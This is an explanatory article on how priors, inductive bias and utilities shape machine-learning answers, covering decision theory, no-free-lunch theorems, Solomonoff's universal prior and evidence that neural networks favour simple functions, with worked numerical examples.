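# Built-in priors, background information and utilities in machine learning, and why they must match the real problem

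## What is built into a learning algorithm before it sees any data?

A machine-learning algorithm uses a set of worked examples, the training data, to produce answers for cases outside the set. Two algorithms trained on the same data often give different answers. Suppose the data are three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), where the first number is an input and the second is the correct output, and we want the output for an input of 10. Linear regression, which fits a straight line, gives 10. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the output of the closest training example, gives 3. Both methods reproduce all three training examples exactly, so the difference must come from what was built into the algorithms before training.

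Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to take those contents apart. Porta Mana and Mæland (2025), in *ADA511 0.4*, a set of course notes for future data and AI engineers, build the whole subject on it. Their ideal learner works out one quantity:

P(Dₙ₊₁ | D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, I)

The vertical bar means "given". D₁ to Dₙ are the training examples, Dₙ₊₁ is a possible answer in a new case, and I is the background information, which is everything the learner assumes before it sees the training data. For linear regression, I includes the assumption that outputs lie near a straight line. The notes provisionally match I with an algorithm's architecture (its internal structure and parameters), but a later chapter, *Third connection with machine learning*, calls the match only "somewhat convincing".

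The formula also doesn't specify how to choose a single label, which most classifiers must return. It only gives a probability for every possible answer. In decision theory, the choice depends on utilities. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome of a decision is, and a loss is a utility with its sign reversed. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

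The chapter *Basic decision problems* applies this to an assembly line. An electronic component has a 90% chance of working for a year. Accepting a component that works gains 1 dollar, accepting one that fails loses 11, and discarding it gains nothing. The expected utility of accepting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2 dollars, so the factory should discard the component even though it will very probably work.

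A program that always picks the most probable label implicitly uses utilities that count every right answer as equally good and every wrong one as equally bad. *First connection with machine learning* (2024) reports a simulation in which 100,000 components go through the same assembly line, each with a 5%, 20%, 80% or 95% chance of lasting the year. The program that maximised correct guesses was right 87.4% of the time and lost 26,033 in total. The program that maximised expected utility was right only 72.7% of the time but gained 10,086. Nearly all of the gap comes from the roughly 25,000 components with an 80% chance of working, because accepting one has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 × 11 = −1.4.

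### Three sources of disagreement

Once the background information and utilities are fixed, the rules of probability and the maximisation of expected utility lead to one best answer, or to several that tie. According to *Second connection with machine learning* (2024), algorithms with the same training data can therefore disagree for one or more of three reasons: they contain different background information and hence different initial probabilities, they contain different utilities, or they approximate the calculation differently.

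Background information enters the calculation through the prior, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses or outcomes before it sees the training data. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on the data, which gives the posterior. *Inference about frequencies* (2024) illustrates both with a prospector on Mars who wants to know whether a rock contains haematite, an iron ore. The prospector is sure that either two thirds or one half of the rocks contain it. The prior gives these two hypotheses probabilities of 75% and 25%, which implies a 62.5% chance that the first rock contains haematite. The prospector then examines another rock and finds none. The posterior probabilities are 66.7% and 33.3%, and the chance for the first rock drops to 61.1%.

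The two frequencies make up the prospector's model class, the set of hypotheses a learner can represent. If only a tenth of the rocks contain haematite, the model class is misspecified, meaning that it contains no hypothesis equal to the truth. The prospector's estimate can never fall below one half, however many barren rocks turn up. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described the same problem in programs that express what they learn in a fixed language and so cannot learn any concept the language is unable to describe.

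Many algorithms have no explicit prior but still have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one pattern over another that fits the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey quotes Tom Mitchell's original 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. The straight line and the nearest neighbour in the opening example are two such biases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that a Bayesian statistician sets the bias openly at the start by choosing a prior. Every learner needs some bias, because examples alone never determine the answer for an unseen case.

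Porta Mana and Mæland go further and argue that any method said to avoid a prior has a hidden one. This is a little too strong for real software, because an algorithm whose answers break the rules of probability need not correspond to any single prior. Under their own scheme, the discrepancy would count as an approximation.

Utilities are just as hard to avoid, and programmers often adopt a default one. The chapter *Utilities* (2025) calls squared loss, which penalises an error by its square, "extremely abused". If a power-plant operator supplies 175 megawatts, squared loss gives the same penalty, 100, whether demand is 165 or 185. If a shortage is worse than a surplus, the chapter suggests doubling the penalty for a shortage, which makes it 200 when demand is 185. Given the same demand forecast, an operator using this utility would supply more power than one using squared loss.

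Decision theory requires probabilities and utilities to be independent. Raising an outcome's probability because the outcome is welcome is wishful thinking. In practice, this independence lets the probabilities and utilities come from different sources. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) describes a function that uses held-out examples to turn a trained classifier's raw output into probabilities. A user then combines those probabilities with the utilities of the problem at hand, so one trained classifier can serve users whose mistakes have quite different consequences.

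Approximation is the remaining source. The exact calculation takes an extremely large amount of computation for large problems, and *A categorization of inferences* (2025) classes most present-day machine-learning algorithms as fast, sub-optimal substitutes for it. Porta Mana and Mæland include deep networks and large language models among these, each with its own kind of approximation. This is more a theoretical interpretation than a measured result, because the amount of computation required also makes it hard to check how far a given network differs from the exact calculation.

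According to the notes, much data cleaning is part of the same problem. An ideal learner would receive the raw, noisy measurements, with what is known about the noise included in I. When engineers filter out the noise beforehand, it is usually because their algorithm cannot handle it, and they risk discarding useful information.

### One set of data, four agents

The prior and the utility can vary separately in the following example. An event has occurred in all 3 trials so far, and an agent must decide whether to act on the expectation that it will occur again. Acting gains 1 if the event occurs and loses L if it does not. Not acting neither gains nor loses anything.

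The agent does not know the event's long-run frequency, p, and needs a prior over its possible values. A standard choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Under Beta(1, 1), all frequencies from 0 to 1 are equally probable. Beta(1, 19) puts more probability on low frequencies and has a mean of 1/20, or 5%.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p³, the probability of three occurrences in a row. *Inference about frequencies* describes the two factors of such a product as how well a hypothesis fits the data and how reasonable it is in the light of the background information. The fit is identical for every agent here, and it is best at p = 1. Any disagreement about the next trial therefore comes from the prior. Averaging p over the posterior gives the probability of the event on the next trial, which after s occurrences in n trials is

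(a + s) / (a + b + n)

With s = n = 3, the Beta(1, 1) prior gives 4/5 and the Beta(1, 19) prior gives 4/23, or about 17%.

The utility then determines when an agent acts. If the event has probability q, acting has expected utility q − (1 − q)L, which is positive only when q exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 1/2 for L = 1 and 9/10 for L = 9. Combining the two priors with the two values of L gives four agents. The last column shows the shortest unbroken run of occurrences after which each agent would act.

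| Prior | Cost L | Probability of the event | Threshold | Expected utility of acting | Choice | Run needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.60 | act | 1 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −1.00 | abstain | 9 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.65 | abstain | 19 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 9 | 0.17 | 0.90 | −7.26 | abstain | 171 |

Three of the agents abstain, and an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart. The agent with the uniform prior and L = 9 expects the event but abstains because a mistake would be too serious. It would act if its L were 1. The agent with the Beta(1, 19) prior and L = 1 would accept a modest risk but does not expect the event. It would act if it had a uniform prior, but lowering its L would not change its choice unless L fell to about 0.2. The agent with the Beta(1, 19) prior and L = 9 has both reasons to abstain,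 so it would still abstain if only its prior or only its L were changed to match the agent that acts.

A shortcut in the calculation can also reverse a decision. Suppose an agent has the uniform prior and L = 9, but uses only the most probable frequency instead of averaging over all of them. After three occurrences in three trials, the posterior is highest at p = 1, so the agent treats the event as certain and would act however large L was. Averaging over all frequencies, with the same prior and utility, gives acting an expected utility of −1.

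More information normally affects a decision by changing the posterior probability. In lecture slides at the University of Edinburgh, Gutmann (2025) uses the same table of losses throughout a decision about mild cognitive impairment and changes only the probability of the condition. Doing nothing has the lower expected loss at the prior probability of 1 in 9, but acting has the lower expected loss once the posterior probability is 2 in 3.

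### What it means to match the real problem

*Second connection with machine learning* says that an algorithm's built-in assumptions and utilities should match those of the real problem as closely as possible, or its answers may be "disastrously wrong". Matching means something different for assumptions than for utilities.

A prior matches the problem when the background information behind it is true of the cases the system will meet. If the three trials come from one machine among many, and the frequency of the event across all the machines follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, then 4 in 23 of the machines that produce the event on all three trials will produce it on the next. In that case, the agent that seemed too slow to update has the right probability. If the frequencies are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right figure is 4 in 5. A prior that does not fit the problem is also called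 misspecified, even when the model class contains the truth, as it does here for both agents.

The data carry some information about which population the machine came from. Three occurrences in a row have a probability of 1/4 if the frequencies are evenly spread and 1/1540 if they follow Beta(1, 19). Someone who thought both populations were possible would take the run as strong evidence for the even spread. But neither agent can reason this way, because each one's background information allows only one of the two populations.

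A utility matches the real problem when it weighs the outcomes as the people who have the problem would. In the four-agent example, only the ratio of cost to gain matters, because multiplying both by ten doesn't change the threshold. *Utilities* recommends setting the numbers by comparing each outcome with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If a person is indifferent between an outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the outcome's utility is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. More trials would not reveal this number, because it depends on what the person wants, and the trials record only how often the event occurs. A test run can expose a bad utility, provided the testers score the system by the real gains and losses. If the assembly-line testers had counted correct answers instead, they would have chosen the program that lost money.

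A prior can be reasonable and still fail to match the real problem. *Inference about frequencies* compares two states of knowledge about a coin. Someone who has examined the coin and found it ordinary gives a very high probability to an even split between heads and tails, and almost none to "always heads". Someone who knows that the coin is a magician's, with two heads or two tails, gives each of those possibilities a probability of one half and an even split zero. Both priors are right for the information behind them. But if the magician has slipped the first person a two-headed coin, that person's prior is badly wrong for this coin, even though they made no error of reasoning. If they gave two heads a prior probability of one in a million, they would have to see 20 heads in a row before a two-headed coin looked as probable as a fair one.

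## Why can no algorithm learn from data alone?

A wrong prior can spoil an algorithm's answers, but designers can't solve this by building in no preferences and letting the training data decide. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s, rule that out. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, proves a simple version by counting.

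Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for m inputs. A function that fits these observations can still take any of k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. For any unseen input and any possible output, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions assign that output to that input. Each prediction about an unseen input therefore agrees with exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data.

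Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19, in which counting starts again at 0 after 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the learner has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the data. They are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0), with about 15 quintillion functions for each value.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which predicts 0. But the cubic function

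f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits just as well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. At x = 0 the product is −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so the cubic predicts 9. Multiplying the product by 2, 3 and so on up to 18 gives 17 more functions that fit. Together, these 19 functions predict every value from 0 to 18 exactly once.

The advice from statistical learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because it is less likely to contain one that fits the data by luck. This arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Judged by size alone, that class is no worse than the straight lines, though it looks contrived. Straight lines also do very badly on some other simple rules, such as rounding down to a multiple of ten.

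A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over all the functions learns nothing about unseen inputs. The data eliminate the functions that don't fit and leave the rest equally probable, so each value of f(0) still has a probability of 1/19 even after the learner has seen the other 18 outputs. Trial and error doesn't help either. If a learner draws functions at random until one passes a test on held-out examples, that function is still random on all other inputs.

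The Beta(1, 1) prior from the four-agent example is also uniform, but an agent using it learns quickly because the prior is uniform over frequencies, not over sequences of outcomes. It gives four occurrences in a row a probability of 1/5 and three occurrences followed by a failure 1/20, while a prior that is uniform over sequences gives each 1/16. A prior can therefore look neutral in one description of a problem and be strongly biased in another.

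### Learning the bias from past problems

Engineers often defend a bias by saying that it worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to this defence. Suppose that every past problem has revealed its whole function. There are kⁿ possible functions, so we can number them and treat the series of problems as one large function that maps each problem's place in the series to the number of its function. By the same count, each possible function comes next in equally many of the large functions that fit the past problems. Past success can support one bias over another only if the learner already expects new problems to resemble old ones.

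A toy model of evolution illustrates why no algorithm can learn from data alone. An infinite population of creatures contains, in equal proportions, every function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to those same numbers. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose function returns the same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. When a new input arrives on the fourth day, only 1 in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the initial population must contain more of some functions than of others. Chemistry may have supplied such a bias in nature, because simple molecular mechanisms form more often than complicated ones.

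### What Wolpert's theorems imply

The worry goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who questioned what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. David Wolpert made it precise for machine learning in 1996. He proved that if all functions are equally probable, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. With two possible labels, that error is 50%.

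The theorem applies only to certain loss functions, such as a simple count of mistakes. Under other utilities, some algorithms do better than others even when the data carry no information. In the four-agent example with L = 9, if the event has a probability of one half, always acting has an expected utility of −4 per decision and always abstaining has 0.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he used the uniform average as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. His more general result, which applies to any distribution of problems, is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well the probabilities it assigns to functions after seeing the data align with their real-world probabilities given the same data. This puts in mathematical form the advice that built-in assumptions should match the real problem.

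Even if some functions are more likely than others in the real world, that alone does not justify a particular algorithm, because the likelier functions might favour a different one. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, which tests several algorithms on held-out examples and picks the one with the fewest errors, while anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most. The two methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all functions. Scientists overwhelmingly prefer cross-validation, so they must share some prior that favours it, but according to Wolpert nobody has stated that prior mathematically.

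### The universal prior

The main reply to the theorems is that real problems are not random draws from all possible functions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that under a uniform prior, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as probable as a blue one. The paper recommends a prior based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more weight.

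Their formal version is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made of random bits by tossing a fair coin. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs p that print x, possibly followed by more, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. If a program has already printed x, longer copies of it with extra bits on the end don't count again. A 10-bit program contributes about one thousandth and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long.

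The universal prior is a weighted average over all predictors that a program can express, so M(x) is at least w × ν(x), where ν is any one of these predictors and w is its weight. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w)

Each side is a total loss in bits, where the loss of a single prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened. If ν has a 1,000-bit program, w is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the universal prior loses at most about 1,000 bits more than ν, no matter how much data there is. That is about a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions, but over 100 predictions the guarantee is useless, because guessing at random loses only 100 bits.

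Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is a free lunch under this prior, meaning that some algorithm has an expected error below one half. In their proof, the algorithm sees all but a few labels in a large set, and if they are all 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. This works because "all ones" has a short program, whereas a string that breaks the pattern at the very end needs a longer one. They call this result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm would do well on badly chosen training data. For example, suppose each of the sixteen four-digit binary numbers is labelled with its first digit. If a learner is trained on only the first eight numbers, every label it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training examples at random would very probably avoid this.

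Wolpert replies that such work doesn't refute his theorems, because it assumes a particular prior and shows that some algorithms do better under it.

The universal prior also has a practical limit, because no algorithm can compute it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives no more than one half. This sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it. Every usable algorithm therefore fails on some pattern that another program could predict perfectly. The argument does not assume that all functions are equally probable.

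### Evidence that real data are simple

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue from experiments that real data have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward such data. They first used a standard program to compress a large set of Amazon reviews. It reduced the reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. If the reviews were a uniform random draw, the probability of compressing them to 393 megabytes would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

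A network that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, because we only need to store its parameters and the corrections to its predictions. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so no network of limited size can do much better than chance on a large set of them. On most of the real data sets, trained networks compressed the labels to well below the size of a plain list.

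The team tested whether one bias could serve unrelated problems by training networks designed for images on tables of data, including airline delays and advertising clicks. They turned each column into a pixel. The networks' design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, which is meaningless for such tables, but they still classified new cases well. A mathematical bound based only on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this performance.

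The results for language models are more mixed. Complexity here is the length of the shortest block that produces a sequence when repeated. Over 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each source, it averaged 98.36 for uniformly random sequences and about 98.00 for untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The difference is statistically clear but tiny. Trained versions averaged between 46 and 61, but they had already learned from a large amount of human text, so their preference for simpler sequences comes partly from that training. On sequences of only ten symbols, untrained models produced the most repetitive ones far more often than the rest.

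In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image classifier, with a larger one, either ViT or Swin. A penalty discouraged the combined system from relying on the larger network unless the data required it. The table gives the accuracy on two small collections of images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on the much larger ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
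|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

The combinations came close to the better of their two parts in nearly every case, although GoogLeNet with ViT fell about three points short on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that one flexible learner can replace several specialised ones, but not that a learner can do without a bias, because the researchers chose the penalty and which network it favoured.

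They also calculate that if an engineer used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models, there is a 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. (The formula they print gives about 2.4.) This limits only the gap between the two errors, so both could still be high. If the labels were random, for example, all 100 million models would perform close to chance on both the held-out examples and new data.

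Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics cannot prove which data sets the world will produce. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the findings, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" In their view, an argument from past success has the same difficulty as learning a bias from past problems.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so there are many universal priors. In the modulo-19 example, someone could design a language in which a one-letter command stands for the cubic and f(x) = x takes a page of code. A universal prior based on that language would favour 9 over 0.

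Changing the language changes a universal prior by at most a constant factor, whatever the string, because any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter of fixed length. That constant can be very large. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a learner with a few hundred observations gets no useful guarantee from the comparison. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in this field still regard the choice of language as largely insignificant because the factor is constant, and prove only theorems that hold for every choice. But according to Ebtekar and colleagues, a suitable language can give the strings of any chosen length almost any distribution, so "simplicity" could describe almost any preference.

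Averaging over languages still requires someone to choose the weight each language gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses a learner with a prior over the machines themselves. If this prior includes every universal machine, the learner's possible priors over data are equivalent to those of ordinary Solomonoff induction.

The choice of language matters even more for a system that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that when the task is to predict a sequence that follows a fixed computable rule, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. They prove that AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, has no comparable guarantee.

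Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, however foolish, such a prior can favor a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the prior gives this world a probability of 99% and an ordinary universal mixture the remaining 1%, and total reward ranges from 0 to 1, then deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Following the policy gives it no evidence against the punishing world, because both possibilities look identical until it deviates. The prior still counts as universal, since it gives every computable environment some weight. Leike and Hutter note that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem.

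### Programs that are short given what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists. They propose measuring a program's length on a computer with access to all the information its designers possess, which they call the "information vantage point". Producing the text of *Hamlet* takes a long program on an empty computer, but only a single download command on one with an internet connection. A short program can also fetch software libraries, a trained model or any programming language the designers have, so the choice of reference language matters less. The vantage point plays much the same role as the background information I in Porta Mana and Mæland's formula.

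The main theorem limits how much any rival can outperform the resulting predictor. The rival's total loss can be lower by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains beyond what was already available, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. A second theorem implies that no short program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. A rival can therefore do much better only if someone has given it information about the data in advance.

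In the modulo-19 example, a short program can settle on f(x) = x from the single example f(4) = 4. To pick out the cubic before it had all three examples, a program would need to contain information equivalent to those examples. This difference between the two functions depends on what people already have available. If the cubic were a standard function in every software library, it would be easy to pick out too.

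The theorem shows only that no realistic alternative would be much better than this predictor, which may still be inaccurate. The predictor is also impossible to compute, and the theory ignores running time and memory. The paper cites early evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate the predictor, but the theorem doesn't depend on this evidence or explain how to build such a system.

### Is simplicity a justification?

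Ebtekar and colleagues name Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg as philosophers who reject the claim that Solomonoff's method is the gold standard for learning from experience. Sterkenburg contrasts the method with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On that view, rationality requires people to hold coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, but doesn't require any particular prior. The prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances, and nobody can justify it absolutely.

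Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior contains an assumption of this kind, namely that a computable process generates the data. This assumption is extremely general, but it is hard to know whether it holds in nature. A defender could make a weaker claim, similar to one the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made for induction, that the method may fail but succeeds whenever any method would. An average over all computable predictors comes close to this, because its total loss exceeds that of each one by no more than a constant. But the average is not itself computable, by Putnam's argument, so no one could use it.

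Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes in only data, whereas many standard algorithms also require a model, which represents the bias. For example, the procedure "choose the function in the class that best fits the data" predicts f(0) = 0 in the modulo-19 example when given the class of straight lines, and 9 when given the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b. If the class is suitably small and there are enough examples, learning theory can guarantee that such a procedure does about as well as the best function in the class, but not that the class contains anything close to the truth. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, there is no "absolute" justification for any such model.

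Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem is relative in a similar way, because it holds for a given vantage point. They think this is enough to justify favouring programs that are short from that vantage point, since nobody can use information they don't have. A critic could accept the theorem and still deny that it gives any reason to expect the predictions to come true.

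## What prior does a neural network have when nobody wrote one down?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. An optimiser, typically stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then changes them in small steps to lower the loss on small batches of training examples. A large network can fit the same training data with many different functions, and its designers' choices make some of them much more likely than others, even though nobody writes down a prior. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's inductive bias to its architecture, starting weights, optimiser, regularisation and loss function, and to when training stops.

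Architecture can rule out functions. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so if it can detect a pattern in one corner, it can also detect it in the others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to get this design from a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, by removing most of the connections and forcing the rest to share weights.

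The random starting weights matter because the optimiser begins its search there and reaches some solutions more easily than others. The optimiser's settings also matter. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained one network on images of handwritten digits and got an average error of 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Taking steps four times as large with the bigger batches lowered the error to 2.14%.

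Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, often a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of a normal prior on the weights. If the prior on each weight w has mean 0 and variance s², that weight adds w²/(2s²) to the penalty. When the loss is also a negative log-probability, minimising their sum finds the most probable weights under that prior.

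Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored photographs with the same labels. This makes the network more likely to learn a function that treats a photograph and its mirror image alike, which would be a false assumption if the network had to tell left hands from right hands. Pretraining replaces the random starting weights with weights from earlier training on other data, so what the network learned from that data becomes background information for the new task.

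### The prior over functions

Many different settings of the weights can compute the same function, so a simple distribution over weights can produce a very uneven distribution over functions. The prior over functions makes this precise. If we draw the weights w at random, as at the start of training, then

P(f) = probability that the network with weights w computes f

We can work out the prior by hand for a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Both are positive a quarter of the time and both are negative a quarter of the time. Otherwise they have opposite signs, and their sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. The output for (0, 0) is always 0, so the other three input pairs leave eight conceivable functions.

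| Function | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | f(1, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| exactly one of them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody chose these probabilities, but they are enough for the unit to generalise. If the only training example is f(1, 0) = 1, three functions fit it, with posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the probability that f(1, 1) = 1 is 3/4. With a uniform prior over the eight functions, it would be 1/2. The unit also cannot represent two of the eight functions, so no amount of data would let it learn "x₁ and x₂".

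In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used sampling to measure the same quantity for a larger network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

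Over 10 billion draws, the frequencies closely followed a rule under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one turns up about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Extended to every function, the rule implies probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because no feasible sample could reveal the rarest functions.

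The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and found that every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that its string kept repeating earlier patterns. Other measures of complexity gave similar results. They found the same relationship in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 real images.

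A short argument explains why common functions should be simple. A function that appears once in a thousand draws must be among the thousand most common. To identify it, we only need a description of the network and a rank of about 10 bits. In general, a function with probability P needs at most about log₂(1/P) bits beyond the description of the network, which gives a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

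where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants for the network. The bound does not prove that a network has any bias. It implies that functions with high probabilities, if there are any, have to be simple ones.

### Does training follow this prior?

SGD follows the slope of the loss from one starting point rather than applying Bayes' rule to this prior. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues asked whether SGD still finds each function with roughly the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it.

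Their main test was to tell even digits from odd ones after training on 10,000 images. They treated each possible labelling of 100 test images as a separate function, which gives about 10³⁰ of them. They trained a million networks from different random weights and also drew a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. (Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images by luck, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers get wider.)

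The two methods shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the bias is in place before training starts. They found similar agreement for several other architectures, optimisers and data sets, including film reviews.

SGD and Bayesian sampling no longer agreed closely when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. SGD's average error was then 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Bayesian samples, and only 24.3% of the SGD runs produced a labelling that the Bayesian sampling also found. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the training data no longer made a few functions far more probable than the rest, so the details of the optimiser had more influence. All these tests used small networks, two classes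 and at most 100 test images. They are meant to explain why networks generalise at all, and differences of a percentage point or two, which engineers care about a great deal, can still come from the optimiser.

### What happens when the bias gets weaker

A network that favours simple functions might generalise well for some other reason. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of this preference while keeping the data fixed. They used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. In deep tanh networks, a wider spread of starting weights makes the outputs more erratic and weakens the preference for simple functions.

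The networks had ten layers and learned functions of seven binary inputs from 64 of the 128 possible cases. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 8 made many more errors on the other 64 cases than networks with a spread of 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fit the 64 examples did no better than chance on any target, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

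The networks with the wider spread were still strongly biased toward simple functions. By the paper's estimate, their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That was not enough to offset the growing number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks with a spread of 1, the probability of each individual function roughly halves with each bit, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability fell only by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit, functions 100 bits more complex would together get 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much probability as the simpler ones. A learner with that prior would usually fit the data with a function that is far too complicated.

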